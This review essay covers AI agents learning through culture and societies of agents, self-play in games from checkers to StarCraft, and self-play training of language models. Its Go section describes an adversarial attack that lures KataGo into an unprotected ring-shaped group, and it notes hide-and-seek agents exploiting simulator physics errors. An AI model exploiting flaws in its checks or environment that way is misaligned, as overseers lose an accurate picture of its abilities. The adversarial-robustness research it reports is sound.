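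Their evidence from AI is a study of two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' written reasoning resembled a conversation in which speakers with different points of view questioned and corrected one another. The researchers strengthened this pattern and found that it contributed to the models' accuracy on hard problems. The result supports the idea that argument improves reasoning. But each argument took place within a single model, which weakens the case for using several agents.

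The two conclusions can even conflict. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compare societies to earlier mergers in evolution, such as when cells joined into bodies and insects into colonies, in which the members usually became simpler. Some ants, for example, belong to specialised castes with smaller brains. Clever members are more useful to a group but harder to control. Humans are an exception so far, perhaps because people move between overlapping groups and no single group controls them. A developer might likewise get the best team from narrow, predictable agents, but these would learn less from working together than independent rivals would.

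### Culture or better brains?

The premise that human power came from accumulated knowledge was central to a long dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argued on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. Yudkowsky thought it could, because he believed powerful insights into the design of minds remained to be found. He believed this partly on the grounds that humans had completely dominated chimpanzees despite being closely related to them, and that a chimpanzee cannot work as a scientist in human society.

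Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, replied that the main human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but in his view culture brings only small benefits until there is enough to support it. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wide travels gave people more use for it. A modest difference between the species could therefore lead to an enormous difference in power. When farming and industry began, latecomers gained a lot by copying the pioneers, but chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough to do the same. Chimpanzees can't do science, but people of low intelligence can't do it at the highest level either, and Hanson saw no reason to think that these people's brains have a different design.

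If Hanson is right about the threshold, agents that share knowledge may gain almost nothing until they can do it reliably, and then gain a great deal. Disappointing results from early groups of agents would then be weak evidence about later ones. But Hanson did not expect one group to get far ahead of everyone else. He thought most progress came from many small innovations by many people, and that powerful AI would depend mainly on large amounts of knowledge and computation.

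*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about fifteen years after the debate began, gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. Computation had mattered much more than Yudkowsky expected. The result on knowledge is less clear. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project in which people entered facts and rules by hand, but language models learned far more from ordinary text with a fairly simple general design. The content was essential, as Hanson said, but so was a general method for learning it. Humans may also need both, since a chimpanzee raised in a library would not learn what the books contain.

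### Did evolution overlook culture?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, has an explanation for the speed of the human rise that would not apply to AI. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to accumulate culture, because an individual gains little by passing on knowledge, even if the group benefits greatly. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but there was little selection pressure for them. Once there was, progress was sudden. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful all along, so they can be expected to add such abilities as soon as they begin to help.

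Christiano's argument is about the pace of progress and leaves open how much AI agents could gain from culture. If a few simple changes would have been enough for chimpanzees to gain from culture, the same might be true of AI.

Ngo doubts that selection was the whole explanation. Culture may simply have been of little use to animals that copied badly. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and that the skill dies out at the first failure. A chain of learners then lasts on average for

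1 / (1 − p)

attempts. At 90% accuracy that is 10 attempts, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. Small improvements in copying can therefore make a large difference to how much a group accumulates, even if selection acts steadily. Ngo gave a 40% chance that low usefulness was the main reason other species lack advanced culture, 45% that evolution had not selected for it directly, and 15% that it was too complex for them to acquire. He called these numbers very rough.

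Ngo also thinks AI developers could overlook something equally important, as the field did when it largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Even if developers know what ability they want, they may not know how to train for it. For example, an agent rewarded only for finishing its own task has no incentive to leave good notes for the next agent. Its training would neglect culture for much the same reason evolution did.

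In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope attributes the sudden change to culture. Every animal learns throughout its life, but without culture almost all of that learning is lost when it dies. Culture preserved part of what each human generation had learned through billions of small steps. Pope compares this to gaining access to a resource about a billion times larger than the one evolution had been using, and sees no untapped resource of that size in AI research. Developers can already train a new model on what people and earlier models have written, so some learning already carries over from one generation of models to the next.

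*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, questions how much anyone can infer from the comparison. Human children today are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but it doesn't follow that their ancestors' talent for absorbing it caused the human rise. The trait may have developed along the way. Chihuahuas are more loyal and harmless than wolves, but a hidden surplus of loyalty in their ancestors is not what turned them into chihuahuas. This is a fair objection to claims about what caused the human rise, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that people now depend on inherited knowledge.

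### Language models already have human culture

Evans and colleagues call language models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". Such models can explain how to make manioc safe to eat before they interact with any other agent. Pre-training has already given them much of what culture gives a person, so they can't gain that part again from a society of agents.

It could still help them find things that nobody has written down. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish between absorbing human knowledge and creating more of it, and they expect the supply of human data to become a bottleneck. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that high-quality training text will run out later this decade. Models can write more text, but training them repeatedly on their own unfiltered output makes them worse, as unusual examples gradually disappear.

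One solution is to spend extra computation searching for better answers and then train the model on the best of them. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, improved this way. AI systems can now also create new knowledge outside games. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. The supply of human text therefore does not set a fixed limit on what AI can know. But a single model can also search for answers and learn from those that pass a check, so new knowledge need not come from a society of agents.

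### Copies don't need teachers

Human culture has to begin again with every child, whereas a copy of a trained model has all the original's skills at once. In Henrich's formula, α, the usual loss in copying, would fall to zero, and even a tiny population would never lose a skill. But exact copying also reduces β, the variation in learners' results, which is what gives a large population its advantage. With α at zero, the improvement per generation is

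Δz̄ = β(0.577 + ln N)

For 1,000 learners and β = 1, this is about 7.5. If 1,000 copies of one model vary only a tenth as much, β is 0.1 and the result is about 0.75. Reaching 7.5 at that β would take more than 10³² copies. Henrich did not design the formula for software, and copies can differ through chance, instructions and experience. Still, the formula suggests that a developer would gain more by making the agents more varied than by running many more of them.

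Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a group made up of copies of one model can achieve synergy. They say human groups gain in two ways: many people can work at once, and specialists have abilities that others lack. In today's teams of agents, specialisation often amounts to giving the same model different instructions, so most of the benefit comes from working in parallel. Human specialists differ more deeply, because someone who spends twenty years working on bridges can't use that time to learn medicine.

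Copies of an agent still need a way to share what each discovers after the copying. Developers can sometimes merge what two networks have learned by averaging their weights, but commenters on the Hanson–Yudkowsky retrospective pointed out that this generally requires the networks to share a starting point and early training. When merging isn't possible, agents depend on something like teaching, through notes or further training.

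### A larger model instead of a larger society

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that the body and its energy supply limited human brain size, and that language eased this limit by letting people spread knowledge across many brains. If culture was a way around this limit, AI developers may have less use for it, because they can train a larger model.

The resources for doing so have grown quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, which multiply to a factor of about 11 a year. They also point out that human genes change slowly, so most recent gains in human capability had to come from culture and the division of labor. The closest thing AI has to genes is its code and hardware designs, which can change much faster. Improvements to individual systems could therefore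 matter more for AI than they did for humans.

This route also has limits. Larger models need more data and can be expensive to run for long periods, and moving data between thousands of chips takes time. Meanwhile, running many agents is getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They find it hard to deny that millions of human-level AIs working at great speed would together be superintelligent, even if none were individually.

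That may well be true, but it only compares the society with one of its members. Human history can't show how a society compares with a larger model or a single agent that uses as much computation.

### Collective stupidity

Groups can also make their members' judgment worse. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a blog post responding to Evans and colleagues, the network researcher Petter Holme (2026) objects that the argument from human history counts only the successes. He gives the public debate about AI and the diminishing returns to scientific research as examples of collective stupidity. He suggests that collective intelligence brought humanity to its present state of knowledge, but that collective stupidity may now cancel it out. AI agents that learned from us and worked in similar societies might get stuck at the same point. Holme says nobody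 knows whether this is the case. He would rather researchers stopped relying on analogies with human society, including his own.

The slowing of science is weak evidence for Holme's suggestion. Genewein and colleagues cite research showing that output per researcher usually falls as a field matures, but this could happen because the easier discoveries come first, which would slow even a perfectly organised group. Holme is right, though, that the record includes failures. The Polar Inuit had social learning and strong norms, and one of those norms led them to bury their kayaks. Social life alone doesn't guarantee progress, so it matters how a group of agents is organised.

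Evans and colleagues would agree with this last point, since they want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They say a courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. Genewein and colleagues think AI organisations could have an advantage over human ones, because copies of a model may share the same goals and exchange information very quickly. The head of such an organisation could talk to every member without going through layers of managers. But in Derex and Boyd's experiment, the groups whose members could all watch one another settled too early on the first good solution. Copies of one model might settle even sooner, because they tend to favour the same solutions from the start.

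## How does self-play produce skill in games?

Games give the clearest evidence that agents can gain lasting ability by training against one another. In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. The idea dates from the 1950s, and by 2017 self-play had produced programs stronger than any human at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It works best when one side's gain is the other's loss, and it can fail badly when players depend on each other.

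### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, described an early form of self-play in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His program scored a position by adding up features such as the balance of pieces, each multiplied by a weight, and looked a few moves ahead for the best score. To find good weights, Samuel had two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to try to move it away from weights that had stopped improving.

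After 8 to 10 hours of machine time, the program could play better than Samuel. It was still no match for checkers masters, as Samuel acknowledged in a follow-up paper. A 1962 game against Robert Nealey gave it a reputation for having beaten a champion, but according to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until four years later.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that started from random weights and learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides. After each move, training shifted the network's estimate of the outcome towards its estimate for the next position, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The first games were so aimless that they often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the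 pieces matched Tesauro's earlier program, which was trained on expert games.

With some hand-designed features added, TD-Gammon lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. It also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had played a risky move called slotting on certain opening rolls. TD-Gammon's analysis rated a different move higher, a few top players tried it successfully, and slotting almost disappeared from tournaments.

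Tesauro thought the dice had helped because they forced the program into a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays only itself might see a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning first from human games and then from self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things. One is p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves. The other is v, an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats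 four steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play. At every step of a line it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that this move has led to so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves the network rates highly, gives neglected moves a chance, and drops moves that turn out badly. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value and the program updates the averages along the line. The share of visits each move received becomes a new list of probabilities, π.
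2. **Play.** The program draws moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
3. **Train.** For each position in the game, training moves p towards π and v towards z.
4. **Repeat.** The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves, which the network then learns.

The training step adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

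l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the result. The term −πᵀ log p multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, sums the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p equals π. The last term, scaled by c, penalises large weights to discourage the network from memorising particular games.

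Suppose a position has three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search visits them 200, 520 and 80 times, so π is 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. The middle term is about 1.12, and it would fall to 0.86 if the network's probabilities matched π. If the network also estimates v = 0.2 and the player to move goes on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Training makes the network rate the second move higher and positions like this one lower.

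The network can learn from search because search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) measured the difference in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played the move the network ranked highest.

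| Program | Training games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, a leading chess program |

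The nine hours of training are a little misleading, since AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. But it beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions during play, about 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The Go researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. The imitating network had learned how people play, which was not the best way to win.

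It is harder to say how much AlphaZero owes to having an opponent, since much of its improvement comes from search, which a single agent does by itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained QZero by self-play without any search during training. After five months on seven GPUs, it played at about AlphaGo's level, so self-play can produce great skill without search.

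### An opponent of the right strength

A learner gains little from an opponent it always beats. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show why with the formula behind Elo ratings. If d is an agent's lead in rating over its opponent, its chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−αd))

where α sets the scale. The slope of this curve tells us how much a small improvement in rating raises the chance of winning:

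dP/dd = αP(1 − P)

For equal players, P is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25α. When an agent has a 99% chance of winning, the slope is about 0.01α, so the same improvement changes its results about 25 times less, and reinforcement learning has almost no signal to learn from. The formula is symmetrical, so the same applies to an agent that loses 99% of its games.

In self-play, the opponent improves as fast as the learner, so P stays near one half. A beginner playing at random faces another beginner, and a master faces another master, so nobody has to arrange a series of progressively stronger teachers. But an even match doesn't guarantee that the players are learning anything useful, since both could be bad.

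### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) give a vivid example of an autocurriculum in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps, which the agents could move and lock in place. Each hider scored 1 while all the hiders were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and each seeker scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The scoring did not reward agents for using objects.

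| Games played | New behavior |
| --- | --- |
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
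| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when hiders locked away the ramps. Agents could ride a box only because the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on an object they were holding.

The agents went through fewer stages when the researchers varied the layout less between games, and training failed when each update used too little data. Baker and colleagues thought six stages were probably all this environment allowed. An autocurriculum continues only while the game has untried strategies left, and a game with boxes and ramps runs out of them much sooner than Go does.

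Most of the skill from hide-and-seek did not carry over to other tasks. Agents that had played it did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of five tests with the same objects. When the task was to build a shelter around an object, they did no better than agents trained from scratch and learned a little more slowly, although they had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too closely tied to the game for the agents to reuse them.

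### When self-play goes in circles

Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its last version has improved overall. This holds in what Balduzzi and colleagues call a transitive game, where every agent has a rating f and the result φ between two agents v and w depends only on the difference:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. Suppose version 1 of an agent always plays rock. Training against it produces version 2, which always plays paper. Version 3 learns to play scissors, and version 4 learns to play rock. Each version always beats the one before it, so a record of those results would show only wins, even though version 4 is identical to version 1.

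Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly cancel its losses to others. One of their test games, Colonel Blotto, is highly cyclic. Each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. (0, 6, 4) beats (6, 4, 0), which beats (4, 0, 6), which beats (0, 6, 4), each time by winning two of the three areas.

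AlphaGo Zero improved steadily without forgetting what it had learned, so Go must be close enough to transitive for ordinary self-play to work. Cycles are more common in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information. StarCraft II, in which players build armies that their opponents can only partly see, has a great many cycles.

### Learning from past opponents

One remedy is to train each new version against the average of all earlier ones, a method called fictitious play. If the first two versions play rock and paper, the average opponent plays each half the time. Paper is still the best reply, because it beats rock and ties with itself, so the third version also plays paper. Scissors is then as good a reply as paper. If ties go to the move that was not just played, the sequence begins rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock. Each version always makes the same move, so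 it remains easy to exploit. The collection of versions improves, however, because its average slowly approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

A plain average gives the weakest early versions as much influence as the strongest. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), where a policy is an agent's way of choosing actions, weigh them more carefully. The version that Balduzzi and colleagues study works as follows:

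1. Play all the agents in a population against one another and record the results in a table.
2. From the table, compute a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mixture of agents that no agent in the table beats on average.
3. Train a new agent to beat that mixture, and add it to the population.

The method starts with only rock and adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is paper alone, so the method next adds scissors. The equilibrium of all three is an equal mixture, which nothing beats, so the search ends after two additions instead of circling forever. In a transitive game, the equilibrium is the best agent, so the method becomes ordinary self-play.

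Balduzzi and colleagues also tried a variant that trains each agent in the equilibrium only against opponents it already beats or ties. It ignores agents' weaknesses because correcting them in every agent would make the population less varied. For example, training rock to stop losing to paper makes it more like scissors. On Blotto and a related game, this variant outperformed the other methods given the same number of training runs, and self-play did worst. But when the researchers kept all the agents that self-play had produced, instead of just the last one, self-play slightly outperformed the standard PSRO method on Blotto. So a good part of the benefit on Blotto came from keeping old agents, which fits Leibo and colleagues' point about the value of a long cultural memory.

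AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained against a league of opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes three main agents, one for each of the game's races. These agents played themselves and past players, and faced the hardest opponents most often. Three "main exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters so that they would look for new strategies. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

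In smaller tests, agents trained by plain self-play had high ratings, but their lowest win rate against any past version of themselves averaged only about 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that also trained against past versions. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players to improve the main agents.

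AlphaStar also depended on human knowledge. Its agents first learned to imitate recorded human games, and this alone put them above 84% of players. Later training penalised them for straying too far from human play. In a test without human data, the rating fell from 1,540 to 149. Without human examples, an agent that knows only ground units is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use an air force.

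### Recent results with simpler methods

Self-play has become much cheaper since these programs were built. Stratego is a board wargame in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. Projects costing millions of dollars had failed to reach top human level at the game, but *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, 2025) reports play far above that level for a few thousand dollars.

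Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players grow armies on a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four GPUs with plain self-play. They used no league or human games and rewarded the agent only for winning. The agent ranked first in every weekly standing over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

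So hidden information alone does not make a league necessary. Generals.io may have fewer cycles than StarCraft. Straka and colleagues also found that the strongest player was a running average of the network's weights over training, rather than the latest network. This averaging may have some of the steadying effect of past opponents in a league. The human who lost 189–67 still won about a quarter of the games.

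### A cheap simulator and a clear winner

Self-play requires an enormous number of games. The Generals.io agent trained for 260 billion time steps, according to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, after its developer made the simulator 10,000 times faster. At one step per second, this training would have taken more than 8,000 years. Tesauro pointed out in 1995 that a backgammon program can generate as much experience as it needs, whereas a program that learns to trade on financial markets may have only a fixed amount of historical data. The simulator also has to be accurate. The hide-and-seek agents became very good at exploiting errors in their simulated physics, and a robot trained in such a simulator would learn tricks that fail in a real room.

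The game must also have a clear result. In AlphaZero's loss, the game's result, z, is the only quantity that doesn't come from the network or from a search guided by it. Without z, the program would be training only on its own estimates. Go programs get z by scoring the final board, but no comparable rule decides which of two essays is better, and self-play with text and code needs a substitute.

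### Blind spots in strong Go programs

Even where self-play works well, it can leave large gaps in a program's skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers trained an adversary specifically to beat it, much as AlphaStar's exploiters trained against the main agents. The adversary learned to get KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect. The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it without computer help to beat several other superhuman programs, whose training had evidently left them with the same weakness.

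Two copies of KataGo would seldom create such a position, so self-play gave the program little practice in handling it. Tesauro had warned of a similar problem, though KataGo's strategy is excellent in nearly all other positions.

KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence by training the adversary further. The adversary then won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, the developers added positions from the new attack as well. After another round of training, an adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The defence lowered the adversary's win rate, but KataGo still often lost in positions that people can handle easily.

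A high rank among human players doesn't show how exploitable a program is. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar played anonymously on a public server, so its opponents couldn't study it over repeated games.

### Private conventions

When one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. In a symmetrical two-player game, it at least breaks even on average. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, because there may be many equally good ways to work together, and a player who has learned one can fail completely with a partner who has learned another.

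Self-play can teach agents conventions that only their training partners understand. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and must lay out five colors in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can inform each other only through a limited number of hints about color or rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" can come to mean "play your leftmost card" for self-play agents. Partners who trained together understand this, but a stranger would take the hint as information about blue cards.

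*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 self-play runs on a miniature version of Hanabi, each from a different random starting point. Different runs settled on different conventions, and players from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate. More training would not have helped, because the conventions were equally good.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed what the agents train for. Let J be the score that two partners achieve together. Self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, π). Other-play instead maximises

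E_φ[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

where φ randomly relabels things that the rules treat alike, such as the colors in Hanabi, for one of the two partners, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. If one player's blue may be the other's red, a private code based on "blue" no longer works.

Suppose two partners score 10 if both follow convention A or both follow convention B, 0 if they follow different ones, and 6 if both choose a safe option that needs no convention. Agents trained by self-play settle on A or B and score 10 together, but they average 5 when paired with agents from another run. Other-play swaps the labels A and B half the time during training, so each convention averages only 5 and the agents learn to choose the safe option. They then score 6 with either kind of partner, which is four points less than self-play agents score with partners from their own run and one point more than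 they average with partners from another.

In full Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored higher with independently trained partners, and in preliminary tests they also did better with people than the best self-play agents. They still have conventions, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that they tend to hint a card's rank to mean that it is safe to play. Relabelling colours doesn't disturb this convention, because the ranks follow a fixed order. Off-belief learning, a later method summarised in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), goes further by first training agents to interpret past actions only by their literal content.

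Agents can also get a convention from outside their training. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language-model agents write Hanabi programs that must work with programs written independently. In one version, all the agents receive the same written set of conventions. The instructions warn that the program with the best self-play score may not be the best partner. The shared conventions make the problem easier because they replace the relabelling used in other-play, but people also usually learn their conventions from others instead of reinventing them.

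Diplomacy is harder because its seven players are rivals who need allies. Even in the version without messages, cooperation broke down when an agent that had learned to imitate human play was then trained by reinforcement learning, according to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that in such games self-play alone cannot guarantee good play with humans, even with infinite computing power. For example, if players could exchange messages, agents trained only with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The paper's method combines self-play with a penalty for straying too far from a model of human play, so the agent keeps human conventions while improving on human moves. The resulting agent did well in games with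 people.

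## Can language models improve through self-play?

Self-play with language needs a substitute for the final score of a game, because a debate between two copies of a language model may not show which one is right. Researchers have tried running code, taking majority votes, using the rules of simple games and checking formal proofs, and the choice largely determines how much the model can improve through training.

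### Setting problems that a computer can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to propose problems and to solve them. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest: the output, an input that would give that output, or the program itself. Each round of training has four steps:

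1. The proposer looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input, or new inputs for an old program.
2. A computer runs the program twice. The task enters the training pool only if the program runs safely and gives the same output both times.
3. The solver attempts tasks from the pool, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights for both roles.

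The solver's reward is for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

The solver learns little from tasks that are far too easy or far too hard, just as a player learns little from badly matched opponents. The proposer therefore gets no reward when the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is one minus the solve rate, so a solve rate of 0.75 earns 0.25 and a solve rate of 0.25 earns 0.75. This rule gives the highest rewards for tasks that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues say it favors tasks of moderate difficulty. For example, if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875.

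This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model specialised in programming, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. "Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means people supplied no practice problems, but the starting model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

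The result was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But that earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues also started from the general version, they reached 46.8, 1.8 points below the earlier model. So self-made problems did about as well as human ones here, but were not clearly better.

Similar methods work wherever a computer can check the result. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model that plants bugs in real software and then learns to repair them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to agents that answer questions with a search engine.

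### Majority vote as the judge

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an outside check on the answers. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each problem ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive problems, is

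r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

This is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

| Solve rate, or agreement in R-Zero | Absolute Zero's proposer | R-Zero's Challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three rounds of this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, but the majority answers became less accurate. When Huang and colleagues checked them against the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, 79% were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In the fourth round, Qwen3-4B-Base's test scores fell sharply.

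Wrong majority answers don't fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when about 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than 50% were right (as judged by another model, Gemini). Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on data they generated themselves also reduced the models' variety and amplified their biases. When one model played both roles, it peaked after the first round and its majority answers were less accurate throughout than when the roles were separate, perhaps because it was too confident about problems it had written itself.

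### Does the problem-setter have to learn?

If self-play works because two learners keep challenging each other, it should matter whether the problem-setter learns too. Both teams tested this by training only the solver.

| Method and starting model | Gain with both roles trained | Gain with only the solver trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 7.4 | 2.4 |
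| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Training the problem-setter helped in all four cases, but the differences are small for tests of this size. In the Absolute Zero results, one more correct answer on a 30-question contest raises the overall average by almost 0.3 points. A single model that practises on problems from an untrained copy of itself gets some of the gain without any autocurriculum between two learners, and in two of the four cases it got most of the gain this way.

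### Learning mathematics from games

Games with fixed rules avoid the problem of judging answers, but skill at tic-tac-toe has little use by itself. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether such skill carries over to other tasks. They had a language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its reward depended only on the game's result.

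After 400 steps of self-play training, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4. Training to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model helped less, raising the average to only 39.7.

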